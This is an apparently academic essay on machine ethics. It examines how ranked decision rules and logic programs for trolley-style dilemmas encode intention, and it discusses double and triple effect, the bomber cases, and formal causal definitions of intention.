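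*Philosophy, Computing, and Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture notes, describes a machine that comes close to this reading, using a Footbridge example from a book by the logician Robert Kowalski. Whenever a train endangers somebody, the "public safety machine" must either save the person or ignore the danger. It also must not kill innocent bystanders. One of its rules counts throwing a person in front of a train as killing, but no rule counts ignoring the danger as killing. The machine therefore rejects the plan to throw the man and ignores the danger to the five.

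In Footbridge, the three-rank rule gives the same answer. But if a programmer also counted turning a train toward a person as killing, the machine would ignore the danger in Bystander too. The lecture notes also point out that a machine that never acts never does anything wrong. Doing nothing is therefore a very easy way to satisfy the first rank, "cause no death".

Philosophers who agree with Judith Jarvis Thomson's later view would accept that Hank has to watch in Bystander. Thomson long held that a bystander may turn the trolley, but in her 2008 paper "Turning the Trolley" she argued that he may not. In a Tanner Lecture, Kamm (2024) examines Thomson's suggestion that the distinction between killing and letting die may eliminate the trolley problem, and tries to help defend Thomson's earlier position.

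Even so, "cause no death" would make the second rank useless. If doing nothing never counts as causing a death, and the agent can always do nothing, then at least one option always passes the first rank. Every intentional killing causes a death, so it fails the first rank, which leaves the second with nothing to rule out. The rule would reduce to "cause no death, then save as many as you can" and would no longer distinguish Hank's switch from Ian's shove.

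The result depends on which omissions count as causes. In Wright's program, inaction counts as an act only if the agent had a prior duty. A trolley driver has such a duty, so a driver who stays on course kills the five. If a designer used that test for the first rank, the driver's two options would tie and the driver would turn the trolley. Hank has no such duty, so he would do nothing.

A designer could go further and count every failure to prevent a death as causing it. Hank's options would then tie on the first rank, and he would throw the switch. This rule differs from "nobody dies" only in ignoring deaths nobody could have prevented, such as the sixth person's. It would let Ian choose the rock in the case with the sixth person, but it would still treat one side-effect killing as equal to three unless the third rank counted deaths.

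### "Fewest deaths first"

The first rank could also mean "fewest deaths." This reading ranks the rock above the lever, and the sixth person poses no problem for it. But, as with any rule that puts the number of lives first, Ian would have to shove the man in ordinary Footbridge, and the ban on intentional killing would only break ties.

If one person were on the main track, shoving and watching would both lead to one death, and the second rank would require Ian to watch. With two people on the track, he would have to shove, so a net gain of one life would be enough to override the ban.

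Bruers (2014) notes that only pure utilitarian consequentialism, which judges acts entirely by their results, requires acting in every trolley dilemma. "Fewest deaths first" would also require acting in all six of Mikhail's cases, because acting always results in one death instead of five. A designer who accepts those verdicts would hardly need the other two ranks.

The third rank would also become useless if it counted deaths, because the options that reached it would always be tied. If it counted rescues instead, it could favour killing. Suppose Hank can turn the trolley onto one man and save all five, or slow it so that four escape and the fifth dies. Each option leads to one death, and neither involves an intentional killing. Counting rescues would require Hank to kill the man on the side track, because that saves five people instead of four.

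### What the first rank is for

The rule is most coherent if the first rank is a yes-or-no test for any death and the third rank counts all deaths. Hank then throws the switch. Ian does nothing if he could use only the man beside him, but he uses a rock if he has one, even when a sixth person is beyond help. The ban on intentional killing also still ranks above the number of lives saved. But the designer has to accept that the first rank never changes the order of the options when the outcomes are certain.

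Ranking "no death" first can still make the decision easier, because an agent that finds a death-free option can take it without working out whether any other option involves an intentional killing. This is useful because the programs depend heavily on hand-written labels for intention, and a wrong label can't affect the choice if the agent never uses it.

The first rank can also serve as an instruction to search for more options. In ACORDA, Ian can shove the rock only if the program contains the fact that a rock is near him. If the programmer leaves that fact out, the program selects watching, and no ranking of the listed options can correct this. An agent told to look for a death-free option first would have a reason to check the footbridge for a rock before choosing to watch.

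The law has a similar requirement, since Wright lists the absence of an alternative among the five elements of the necessity defence. Ian could therefore hardly plead necessity for pulling the lever when there was a rock beside him. But in Wright's program, the programmer enters "no alternative" as a fact, so the program too depends on someone having noticed the rock.

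## Two bomber pilots and the wrong of intending a death

The trolley programs delete options that involve intentional killing, but nothing in them explains why an intended killing is worse than one that is only foreseen. Philosophers usually approach that question by comparing two wartime pilots whose raids kill the same number of people.

In Bennett's version of the case, in *Morality and Consequences* (1981), each raid kills ten thousand civilians. The terror bomber kills them to break the enemy's morale. The tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory and knows that his bombs will kill as many people nearby. Neither pilot wants the deaths for their own sake, and both are equally sure that they will happen. Many people judge that the terror bomber acts wrongly and that the tactical bomber may be justified. Under the three-rank rule, the raids tie on the first rank because people die in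 both, and the second rank then favours the tactical raid.

McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, makes the two cases even more alike. Both pilots make the same movements and drop the same bombs on a military facility next to a children's hospital. Each raid destroys both buildings, kills the same children, and wins a just war. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility, while the terror bomber hits it only because the explosion will be big enough to demolish the hospital.

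Whether a death was intended seems to make no difference to the victim. In *Terrorism and 'Collateral Damage'*, Primoratz compares two people, A and B, one killed on purpose and the other as a side effect, and remarks that "B is just as dead as A". He argues that if killing is wrong because it violates a right to life, both killings violate that right.

### Why the terror bomber might be worse

Augustine thought that private self-defence always came from too much self-love. Thomas Aquinas disagreed, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. He argued that an act can have two effects and that the agent may intend only one of them. Someone who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". The defender must still use no more force than he needs. On one reading in the encyclopedia, Aquinas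 was warning people not to make killing their aim, because a defender who aims at the attacker's death will fight more viciously than self-defence requires. That is a good practical reason in a fight, but it can't distinguish between two pilots whose raids are equally deadly.

The doctrine that grew out of this passage forbids the intentional killing of innocent people, but the second rank of the rule covers the intentional killing of anyone. Suppose a guard can stop a gunman from murdering five people only by killing him. If the gunman's death counts as the guard's means, the rule requires the guard to let the five die. A designer who rejects this result would have to restrict the second rank to victims who threaten nobody.

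Foot (1967) set out the doctrine in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, using the term "oblique intention" for effects that people merely foresee. A worksheet by Women in Parenthesis (2020), a project on Foot and her contemporaries, reprints the passage. But Foot came to prefer a different explanation, based on negative duties not to harm people and positive duties to help them. Her tram driver will break a negative duty whichever way he steers, whereas her judge would break one to fulfil a positive duty. This explains her two cases without mentioning intention, but it doesn't obviously distinguish the pilots, since both harm civilians for the same good end.

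In *The Limits of Objectivity*, his Tanner Lectures of 1979, Nagel tried to explain what is wrong with aiming at harm. When people aim at something, they let it guide them and adjust what they do if it fails to happen. They don't do this for a mere side effect. Nagel's example is a person who can rescue some injured friends only by twisting a child's arm. If the child feels no pain, the person has to twist harder or try the other arm. The child's cry that it hurts is a reason to stop, but the person twisting the arm treats it as a reason to continue. Nagel thinks that evil should repel us, so anyone who aims at it is "swimming head-on against the normative current". The terror bomber is in this position because he has to attack again if the civilians reach their shelters in time, while the tactical bomber can be glad that they escaped.

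Nagel raises an objection to his own account. The person wants the child's pain only as a means, so the good of the rescue seems to guide the whole action. He agrees that it looks this way from outside, to someone choosing between states of the world. But to the person doing the twisting, the pain is the immediate aim. Nagel thinks people cannot give up either point of view, and he calls the conflict a true dilemma with "no natural resolution". His account makes sense of the feeling that intended harm is especially bad, but he doesn't claim to have proved that this feeling should take priority.

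Bennett doubts that the pilots differ even in the way Nagel describes. The tactical bomber may have to overcome political resistance to his raid, evade air defences and repair his bomb-aiming equipment, and all this effort keeps him on a path that leads to the civilians' deaths. The pilots differ only at the end, when the terror bomber would attack again if any civilians survived. This affects the civilians' chances of survival only if the first raid might fail to kill them, and in the example both raids are certain to kill. Bennett is right that the victims' chances are equal. Nagel can still reply that only the terror bomber is ready to attack survivors, even if he never needs to.

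Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, bases his defence on how the agent treats the victims. In what he calls direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they are harmed at least partly as a result. In indirect agency, the agent either intends nothing for the victims or intends something that doesn't contribute to their harm. The terror bomber needs the civilians to be there, whereas the tactical bomber's plan would work just as well if the town were empty. Quinn argues, on loosely Kantian lines, that direct agency adds to the harm a morally offensive presumption that the victims are available for the agent's purposes.

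Bennett had already questioned the idea that only the terror bomber uses people as means. He asked whether the tactical bomber, who drops bombs on the same number of people, is treating them as ends. Quinn's argument can meet this objection because it requires only that using people is a further wrong on top of killing them. The tactical bomber could still be guilty of terrible disregard for his victims.

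### Judging the act and judging the pilot

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought all these defences focus on the wrong thing. In a 1991 article that McMahan quotes, she imagines a pilot who asks whether he may drop his bombs. If intention matters, we have to tell him that he may if he would be aiming at the facility, but not if he would be aiming at the children. Thomson found it absurd that he should decide by "looking inward" at his intention. In her view, the answer depends on what the bombs will do.

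In a 2008 book, T. M. Scanlon also separates the two judgments. According to him, the terror bomber's intention shows a fault in the bomber's reasoning, and we can criticize him for it, but it doesn't make a permissible act impermissible.

Both philosophers support their view with cases in which a bad intention leads to a good act. Thomson's Alfred wants his sick wife to die and plans to give her something he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that surely he may give it to her. Scanlon describes a woman who rescues a man she hates to keep his heir, her political rival, from inheriting the money for a campaign. It would be strange to say that she may not save him. She could hardly choose to do it for a better reason, because people can't choose what they see as a reason.

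McMahan replies to Thomson that people who are still deciding what to do usually have no settled intention that they could inspect. A pilot who already plans to terrorize the enemy can sensibly ask whether he may carry out that plan, and the answer is no. Alfred may give his wife the substance, but not in order to kill her. McMahan admits that Alfred's false belief complicates the case, because what is permissible given the facts may not be permissible given what Alfred believes.

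He answers Scanlon that the doctrine requires people only to avoid wrongful reasons, not to act for the best one. Limiting a rival's campaign money is a selfish reason for saving a life, but it isn't wrongful. He also tests Scanlon's claim about choice by imagining a person who could save a stranger with almost no sacrifice but doesn't care about her and has nothing to gain. The stranger's need is the only reason to help, and this person can't choose to see it as a reason. If permissibility covered only what people can choose in this sense, the person would do nothing wrong by letting her die, which few people would accept.

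A related reply applies the ban to the pilot's plan rather than his feelings. In *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, Delaney applies the doctrine to action plans and treats judging a person's character as a separate matter. The terror bomber may deeply regret the killings, but his plan still includes them. This suits the three-rank rule, which ranks options and can treat each plan as an option.

It doesn't fully answer Thomson, though. In McMahan's hospital case, a machine that listed physical actions would have one entry, "bomb the facility", and the value of *K* would depend on which plan the programmer attached to it. Changing the plan would change the ranking without saving any children. The trolley cases avoid this problem because throwing a switch and shoving a man are different physical acts. When Thomson still thought Hank could turn the trolley, she rejected pushing the heavy man.

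### What the critics put in place of intention

If intention doesn't matter, the critics have to explain the apparent moral difference between the pilots in some other way or deny that it is real. Bennett denies it. McMahan quotes a later book in which Bennett says that what the terror bomber does "may be morally all right", provided that he considers the harm to civilians and looks for less lethal alternatives, as the tactical bomber must also do.

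Others remove the difference by condemning both pilots. Trumbull (2023), in *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War*, argues that double effect cannot justify an attack that will foreseeably harm innocent civilians, because people lose their right to life only by doing something morally relevant. Dumitrescu (2019), in *Double Effect, Pacifism and Intentions*, questions the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that the pilot who bombs a munitions factory merely foresees the deaths. McMahan points out that a strict ban on foreseen killing leads to pacifism in practice, since almost every modern war kills many bystanders.

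Scanlon wants to keep the usual verdicts. In his account, the exception that allows deadly force in war covers only acts that bring a military advantage, such as destroying weapons, so it covers the tactical raid but not the terror raid. McMahan tests this with a third pilot, whose enemy will surrender if support for the war falls below a certain level in its regular referendums. The pilot bombs a district full of the war's supporters and kills enough of them to end the war, without spreading terror or destroying weapons. McMahan argues that military advantage has no value apart from the just cause it serves, so if it can justify killing civilians as a side effect, killing them to achieve the cause directly should be justified too. But most people would find this raid as bad as the terror bomber's.

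Scanlon could reply that the third pilot's killings cause the victory, while the tactical bomber's killings are a side effect of what causes it. Frances Kamm also explains such cases by how harms and benefits cause one another. In *Failures of Just War Theory*, she criticizes the doctrine of double effect's ban on intending harm and considers cases in which terror bombing would be permissible. She also denies that the terror bomber's victims have a right that he bomb only for a good reason.

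McMahan doubts that causal order can matter so much without intention. Suppose the tactical bomber aims only at the facility, but news of the dead children frightens the enemy into surrendering before the loss of the facility has any effect. The deaths then cause the victory, yet it's hard to believe that this makes his raid wrong. McMahan also reports the philosopher Victor Tadros's argument about two falling asteroids. One knocks the trolley away from five people and toward one, and the other knocks a large man into the trolley's path. If causal order mattered in itself, the first event should be better than the second, but they seem equally bad. The dispute matters for the ACORDA programs because their test for an intentional killing is purely causal.

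### Killing people so that they seem dead

Bennett's other objection concerns what the terror bomber intends in the first place. To find out, Bennett asks each pilot whether he would have called off the raid if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on what else the pilot is imagining:

- If nothing else changes, the terror bomber still expects morale to fall and the tactical bomber still expects to hit the factory. Both go ahead.
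- If everything connected with the deaths changes, both call it off. No deaths would mean no fall in morale, but it would also mean that the bombs had missed the factory.
- If only the effects of the deaths change, the terror bomber calls it off and the tactical bomber goes ahead.

Only the last reading distinguishes the two pilots, so Bennett takes it as the best account of what an agent intends as a means. He can't see why such a fine distinction should matter morally.

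Taken strictly, Bennett's test also gives an absurd result. The terror bomber needs the enemy to believe the civilians are dead, and only until the war ends. He would have the same reason to bomb them if he imagined they would all get up unharmed afterwards. By this test, he intends their bodies to be "inoperative" for a while and merely foresees that they will stay that way. In the same way, an arsonist intends a building to be in ashes only until the insurance company pays. Bennett concludes that the notion of an intended means has no clear basis and is unfit to support a moral theory. This is often called the closeness problem, because the death is so close to what the bomber needs that it seems wrong to say he doesn't intend it.

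The three-rank rule has the same problem. Ian needs the heavy man's body to stop the trolley, but the five would still be safe if the man survived. On a strict reading, his death is only a side effect of Ian's plan. Shoving him therefore has *K* = 0 and saves five people, so the rule selects it. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, calls the doctrine "limitlessly permissive" if it relies on so narrow an idea of intention.

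In *Terror, Targeting and Double Effect*, Delaney argues that killing is part of the terror bomber's plan even if the pilot needs only a convincing scene of slaughter. The pilot produces that scene by killing people, not with holograms or mind-altering drugs. Pruss makes the same argument in *Plans and their Accomplishment* but warns that it fails in more sophisticated cases. It also seems to fail for Ian. The man's weight stops the trolley whether or not he dies, so Ian isn't using the death to produce anything.

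Another answer is to count an effect as intended if it is "too close" to the intended one. Foot considered this and saw that it would be hard to draw the line. Bennett adds that nobody had explained what closeness means here or why it should matter morally.

Quinn's version of the doctrine avoids the question, since direct agency doesn't require the agent to intend any harm. He only has to involve the victims deliberately for his own purpose and harm them by doing so. The table shows how both readings apply to the pilots and the trolley cases.

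| Agent | What the plan needs | Intended death, read strictly | Direct agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical bomber | a ruined factory | no | no |
| Terror bomber | civilians who seem dead | no | yes |
| Hank, at the switch | a trolley on the side track | no | no |
| Ian, on the footbridge | a heavy body on the track | no | yes |

The last column contains the verdicts the second rank is meant to give. A designer could therefore set *K* to 1 when the agent kills people by deliberately involving them in his plan, and the rule would again require Ian to watch.

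This wider test also covers some acts that few people would condemn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades and a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. Each act deliberately involves someone in a plan that may kill them. Quinn can allow such acts because he holds only that direct agency needs a greater benefit to justify it. But if *K* recorded direct agency, the three-rank rule would place the soldier's sacrifice below letting his comrades die, however many he saved, unless the designer made an exception for volunteers.

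According to the encyclopedia, no clear resolution of the problem has emerged. In *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014), Nelkin and Rickless defend a secular doctrine built on Quinn's distinction. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023) returns to the "sophisticated" terror bomber, who claims that he only wanted his victims to appear dead. His case matters to lawyers because double effect is meant to support the legal distinction between terror bombing and strategic bombing.

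Moral judgments can also influence how people describe intentions. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a man who turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Many people might say he intended the workman's death, although they would call the same death a side effect if he had turned the trolley to save five people. Programmers who label killings by hand could make the same mistake and record their verdict on the act as a fact about the agent's intention.

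### Intending a death without killing

The distinction between intended and foreseen deaths is easy to confuse with the distinction between killing and letting die. Bennett found a moral theologian who treated the two distinctions as the same, and asked whether anyone would say that the tactical bomber, who drops bombs right onto people, merely allows them to die.

An example from McMahan's 2009 article shows that an agent can also intend a death without killing anyone. A murderer is about to kill an innocent man. A woman could save him by shooting the murderer, but her gun's recoil would break several of her bones, and McMahan assumes that this injury is serious enough to make it permissible not to intervene. She is unusually generous and would normally accept the injury. She stands back only because the innocent man's organs could save several other people, so she intends his death as a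 means of saving them.

The second rank doesn't cover this, since *K* records only killings by the agent. Suppose she could save the man by shouting a warning, without losing anything herself. Somebody dies whether she shouts or keeps quiet, and she kills nobody either way. Silence saves more people, so the three-rank rule requires her to let the murder happen. Nagel would object, because he applies the constraint to harms people intentionally permit as well as those they inflict. A designer who agrees with him should replace "no intentional killing" with "no intended death".

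In McMahan's story, the woman then realizes that the murderer might damage the organs, so she shoots the innocent man in the head herself, just before the murderer would have killed him. The man loses nothing by this, as he was about to die anyway, but killing him still seems wrong. Critics who deny that intention matters morally would probably say that she may let him die but may not kill him. McMahan points out that this distinction, too, depends on what the agent does and makes no difference to how the victim fares. If the critics accept it here, they can't dismiss intention merely because the terror bomber's victims would also die in a tactical raid.

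### A stronger reason or an absolute priority

The bomber cases keep the number of deaths equal, so they can't show that intention should rank above the number of lives saved. A rule that used intention only to break ties would also select the tactical raid. A better test would vary the numbers. Suppose that either raid would end the war, but the tactical raid on the factory would kill 1,000 civilians and the terror raid would kill 100. The three-rank rule selects the tactical raid, even though it would kill 900 more people.

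Most of the defences don't support going that far. Quinn concludes that using people is "harder to justify", which implies that a large enough benefit can justify it. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* likewise describes the doctrine as making intentional deaths harder to justify, all else being equal. If, for example, a side-effect killing were justified when it saved at least two people and an intentional killing when it saved at least ten, Ian would not be permitted to shove the man to save five but would be permitted to do so to save ten. The figures are arbitrary, but saving enough lives would override the ban, as it does in a weighted sum. The second rank has no such threshold, and whether its priority is defensible when very many lives are at stake is a separate question.

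Nagel's argument that aiming at evil differs in kind from merely causing it doesn't establish an absolute ban on intentional killing. In his own example, the intended harm is a child's sore arm. If acting against the normative current were enough to create an absolute priority, it would be wrong to twist the arm even to save a city. A defender of the ban would have to explain what it is about death that gives absolute priority to killing and not to every intended harm, and Nagel's account of aiming doesn't explain this.

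McMahan argues that intention explains many firmly held beliefs better than the alternatives do, but he admits that he might not have included it if he were designing morality from scratch. He gives very little weight to preventing other people's intentional killings. If he could either stop 100 people from being pushed off a cliff or stop 101 others from falling off by accident, he would save the 101. So even if machines should follow the second rank in their own actions, his argument gives them no reason to prioritise preventing murders over preventing fatal accidents.

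Traditional Catholic teaching treats the ban on intentionally killing innocent people as absolute. Bennett notes that people who take their morality from an authority, such as God or their society, can accept a prohibition without being able to say exactly what it covers. That would give a believer a reason to rank avoiding intentional killing above saving the most lives. A programmer would still have to define an intentional killing precisely enough to decide whether Ian's shove is one.

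## The looping track and how a machine decides what was intended

Ned can throw a switch to send the trolley onto a side track, or he can do nothing. The side track loops back to the main one ahead of the five people, so if the loop were empty, turning the trolley would only delay their deaths. But a heavy man is standing on the loop with his back turned. Hitting him would kill him and slow the trolley enough for the five to escape.

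This is the Loop case, which Judith Jarvis Thomson published in 1985. Like Hank in Bystander, Ned throws a switch that sends the trolley toward a man already on the track. But like Ian's rescue in Footbridge, Ned's works only if the trolley hits someone. Somebody dies whatever Ned does, so his options tie on the first rank of the three-rank rule. The verdict therefore depends on whether he would be killing the man intentionally.

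The doctrine of double effect forbids the turn because the collision is what saves the five, which makes it a means to the rescue. Most people in Mikhail's research also judged the turn impermissible, but Pereira and Saptawijaya cite the philosopher Michael Otsuka, who writes that it strikes most moral philosophers as permissible.

### "In order to" and "because"

Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect is one way to defend the philosophers' view. Double effect distinguishes harms an agent intends from harms the agent merely foresees. Kamm adds a third possibility, in which someone acts *because* a harm will occur but not *in order to* make it occur. Her doctrine can permit this, but it still forbids acting in order to bring about a harm.

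Kamm divides Ned's choice into two problems. The first is that the trolley is heading for the five, and turning it away solves that. But the turn creates a second problem, because the loop will bring the trolley back. Hitting the man on the loop solves this second problem by slowing the trolley. Ned would not throw the switch if the loop were empty, so he throws it because the trolley will hit the man. But according to Kamm, he need not throw it in order to hit the man.

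The same structure occurs in harmless cases. Suppose a cyclist takes a steep shortcut to get home sooner. The descent would carry her onto a busy road too fast, but the path climbs again at the bottom and will slow her down. She would not take the shortcut without the climb, so she takes it because she will have to ride uphill, but not in order to ride uphill.

Ian can't describe his shove this way. Shoving the man helps the five only by putting his body in front of the trolley, so the collision is the purpose of the act, and both doctrines forbid the shove.

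A supporter of double effect can reply that Ned's turn doesn't help the five by itself either. One trolley threatens them, and sending it round a loop removes the danger for only a few seconds. Kamm has to treat turning the trolley away as a real step toward the rescue, even though it would achieve nothing if the loop were empty. She also has to reject the common assumption that anyone who intends an end intends the means to it. The title of her 2000 paper on the doctrine ends with "Why a Rational Agent Need not Intend the Means to His End".

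Ned's behaviour at the switch can't settle whether he was aiming at a collision or only relying on one, because he would throw the switch in the same circumstances either way. A difference might appear if the man stepped off the loop and Ned could push somebody else onto it. If Ned had been aiming at a collision, his plan would already give him a reason to push, but if he had only been relying on one, he would have to adopt a new aim.

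### A man on the loop and a man pushed onto it

Pereira and Saptawijaya used this contrast to program triple effect. In their third version of Loop, either a man is already standing on the loop or the loop is empty. If it is empty, Ned can throw the switch and then also shove a man onto it. Three lines do most of the work:

```
end(save_men,standing_hitting) <- man_stand_sidetrack, turn_side.
end(save_men,placing_hitting) <- place_man_sidetrack, turn_side.
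intentional_killing <- end(save_men,placing_hitting).
```

The first line covers a man who was already on the loop, and the second a man whom Ned put there. In both cases the five live and one man dies. Under the third line, only the second outcome is an intentional killing, so the ban rules it out. In the reported result, Ned throws the switch if the man is already on the loop and watches if the loop is empty.

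The published preference rules can't produce that last step, because they compare `die(N)` with `ni_kill(K)` and no outcome in this version contains `ni_kill`. With an empty loop, five people die whether Ned watches or throws the switch without shoving anyone, so the number of deaths doesn't explain the choice to watch either.

Pereira and Saptawijaya explain the distinction with a feature of ACORDA called inspection, which checks whether something is true without adopting any new hypothesis. "Because" applies when the man is already standing on the loop, since inspection is enough to find him. If the loop is empty, Ned has to put someone there "in order to" stop the trolley, and the program has to adopt the further hypothesis that he shoves someone.

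This works for Ned, but it gives no clear answer for Victor, whose switch drops a man from a footbridge into the trolley's path. Victor needs no second action, just as Ned needs none when the man is already on the loop. But Victor also puts the man in the trolley's path, as Ned does when he shoves someone. A programmer could use either feature as the test, and the two tests give opposite answers.

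The test also leaves the decision about intention in a line that someone has to write. The line below, added to the program, would turn triple effect back into double effect:

`intentional_killing <- end(save_men,standing_hitting).`

Berreby and colleagues make a similar complaint about the earlier label `i_kill`, which the program derives from the conditions `human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N)`. They point out that none of these conditions shows whether the killing is intentional. A programmer could attach the same conditions to `ni_kill` in another case, and the two programs would then contradict each other.

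### The same switch with an empty side track

Dietz Saldanha and colleagues replace the label with a counterfactual question, which is about what would happen if some fact were different. Their agent checks whether it would still save the people on the main track if nobody were on the side track. Their versions have two people on the main track instead of five.

For Bystander, the program answers the question in three steps:

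1. It works out what happens if Hank does nothing and if he changes the switch. Two people die in the first case and one in the second, so it prefers the change.
2. It replaces the man on the side track with a clear track and runs the change again.
3. It permits the change if the two people on the main track are still alive at the end of the second run.

Hank passes because the trolley leaves the main track whether or not anyone is on the other one. In Loop, the answer to the question is no, because the trolley comes back and kills the two. The man's death is therefore a means, and double effect forbids the turn. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues give these verdicts on which rescues are permissible:

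| View | Bystander | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect | change the switch | none | none |
| Triple effect | change the switch | change the switch | none |
| Utilitarian | change the switch | change the switch | throw the man down |

The counterfactual produces the double-effect verdict on Loop, but not the triple-effect verdict. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues interpret triple effect as distinguishing direct from indirect intentional kills. For Loop, they enter the assumption that changing the switch is not a direct intentional kill, because the man's death is not an immediate effect of changing it. For Footbridge, they enter the fact that throwing the man down is a direct intentional kill.

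The difference between those two entries depends partly on how the throw is described. In the Footbridge program, the throw immediately puts a dead body on the track, before the trolley has moved. A programmer could equally have the throw put a living man on the track and let the trolley kill him, as it does in Loop. His death would then be as indirect as the death of the man on the loop, and the reason for treating the cases differently would be gone.

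The same is true of the man whom Ned shoves onto an empty loop. Pereira and Saptawijaya count this as acting in order to kill, so their program forbids it. A ban on direct kills would permit the shove if it leaves him alive until the trolley arrives. Both groups say they are modelling Kamm's doctrine, but they programmed different distinctions.

The counterfactual test needs care too, because its result depends on what someone chooses to remove. Suppose a second heavy man stands behind the first on the loop. The trolley will hit the first man and slow down before it reaches the second. If the program removes only the first man, the second one stops the trolley and the people on the main track still live. The first man's death then counts as a side effect, so putting another person in danger has made the turn permissible.

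Dietz Saldanha and colleagues avoid this by asking about a side track with no human on it, which removes both men. They acknowledge that their examples are hand-crafted and that the idea of a minimal change needs a closer look.

### Hitting the man and killing him

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention by what the agent is trying to change. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. The definition uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that show how each depends on the others, and a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each result is for the agent.

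To find out what an agent intends, the method holds a set of outcomes at the values the action would give them, then supposes that the agent does something else. If the alternative is now at least as good as the action, those outcomes were enough to motivate the action. If no smaller part of the set would have been enough, the agent intends to affect every outcome in it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply this to Loop with three yes-or-no outcomes: the trolley hits the man (*TH*), the man dies (*D*), and the trolley stops before it reaches the five (*TS*). The equations are *D* = *TH* and *TS* = *TH*, so the collision causes both the death and the stop. Assume Ned cares only about minimizing deaths. If he throws the switch, one person dies. The middle column of the table gives the number of deaths if he does nothing, with one outcome held fixed.

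| Held fixed while Ned does nothing | Deaths, with hitting and dying separate | Deaths, with hitting and dying combined |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| The trolley stops | 0 | 0 |
| The trolley hits the man | 1 | no such variable |
| The man dies | 6 | 1 |

Ned intends an outcome if holding it fixed would bring the deaths down to one or fewer even if he did nothing. The trolley's stopping meets this test. So does the collision, because if the trolley were going to hit the man anyway, Ned could get the same result by doing nothing. The man's death does not meet the test. If he died while the trolley continued on the main track, six people would be dead, and Ned would still have a reason to throw the switch. Holding both the death and the stop fixed would make doing nothing as good as throwing the switch, but that set isn't minimal because the stop alone is enough. Ned therefore intends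 to hit the man but does not intend to kill him.

The last column uses a simpler model without the collision variable. Its equation is *TS* = *D*, so the death itself stops the trolley. Holding the death fixed now also stops the trolley, so one person dies if Ned does nothing. Throwing the switch has the same result, so Ned intends the death.

The track, the man and Ned's wishes are the same in both columns. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest that the simpler model is right for somebody who "cannot even imagine" hitting the man without killing him. But this means that a machine with a more detailed model will tend to count as intending fewer deaths, and that an engineer could make a killing unintentional by adding a variable.

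This is a formal version of Bennett's problem about the terror bomber, who needs his victims only to seem dead. With separate variables, the death Ian causes also counts as unintended, because his case has the same equations. Shoving the man makes the trolley hit him, and the collision causes both the death and the stop. The method therefore gives Ian and Ned the same verdict in each model. It can agree with double effect by counting both deaths as intended, or reject it by counting neither, but it can't produce Kamm's verdict that only Ian acts wrongly.

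A designer can get more stable results by changing which killings count under the second rank. In the detailed model, Ned and Ian both intend the collision, which is fatal. If the rule counted any killing in which the agent intends an effect on the victim that causes his death, both would violate it under either model. Hank would not, because his rescue does not depend on hitting anyone. This revised rule is close to Quinn's idea of direct agency and has the same difficulty with acts such as risky surgery.

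What counts as intended can also depend on which alternatives the method considers. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken another job that pays the same and pleases his parents, or no job. If the method compares his choice with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If it compares his choice with the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money anyway. The basic trolley cases have only one alternative, but a vehicle usually has several, and its designer would have to decide which ones to include in the comparison.

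### Tracing the rescue back to its causes

Another approach is to check what caused the rescue. Berreby and colleagues describe the world without moral terms and state the ethical rules separately. Under these rules, an event is undesirable if it takes away something people have a right to, such as life. An act is impermissible if it causes one undesirable event that prevents another.

Their program includes the Bystander and Footbridge rescues but not a loop. If a programmer adds a loop, the rule forbids Ned's turn without anyone having to enter a label for intention. Throwing the switch leads to a crash with the man on the loop, which is undesirable because it kills him. That crash also removes the trolley from the track, which prevents the crash with the five.

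Berreby and colleagues assume that using an event as a means is equivalent to intending it, so they combine two conditions of double effect into one rule. Kamm rejects that assumption. Berreby and colleagues leave triple effect to future work and say that they first need better ways of expressing intention.

Their program also treats the crash as a single event that both kills the man and stops the trolley. Suppose a programmer split it into a collision, which stops the trolley, and a death that follows. The collision would no longer be undesirable in itself, because the death would be a separate event. The death would still be undesirable, but it wouldn't prevent anything. The rule would therefore permit both Ned's turn and Ian's shove.

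Sarmiento and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of describing actions too crudely. Some programs record the death of the man on the side track as a built-in effect of pulling the lever. That makes pulling it bad in itself, as though the agent had shot him. They recommend that the action change only the trolley's movement and that later events cause the deaths. This is good advice, but it sets no limit on how finely to divide an action. A programmer who kept dividing could end up with the separate collision and death that make Ian's shove permissible.

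They also propose a better test for causes than asking whether the result would have happened anyway. Under the NESS test, which comes from the legal scholar Richard Wright, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. Their example is a lake that two factories pollute at the same moment, each with enough waste to make the water undrinkable. If one factory had not polluted the lake, the other would still have made it undrinkable, so neither counts as a cause under the counterfactual test, but both do under the NESS test.

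The test would help when a second man stands behind the first on the loop. The collision with the first man is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to stop the trolley. The first man is therefore a cause of the stop, even though the second man would otherwise have stopped the trolley.

However, the same reasoning causes trouble in Oscar's case, where a man, Jack, stands in front of a rock. Suppose Jack is so heavy that his body stops the trolley before it touches the rock. The collision with Jack caused the stop under the NESS test, but his death is a side effect under the counterfactual test, because the rock would have stopped the trolley without him. A designer has to decide whether a "means" is what actually brings about the rescue or what the rescue needs, and Oscar may save the five only under the second reading.

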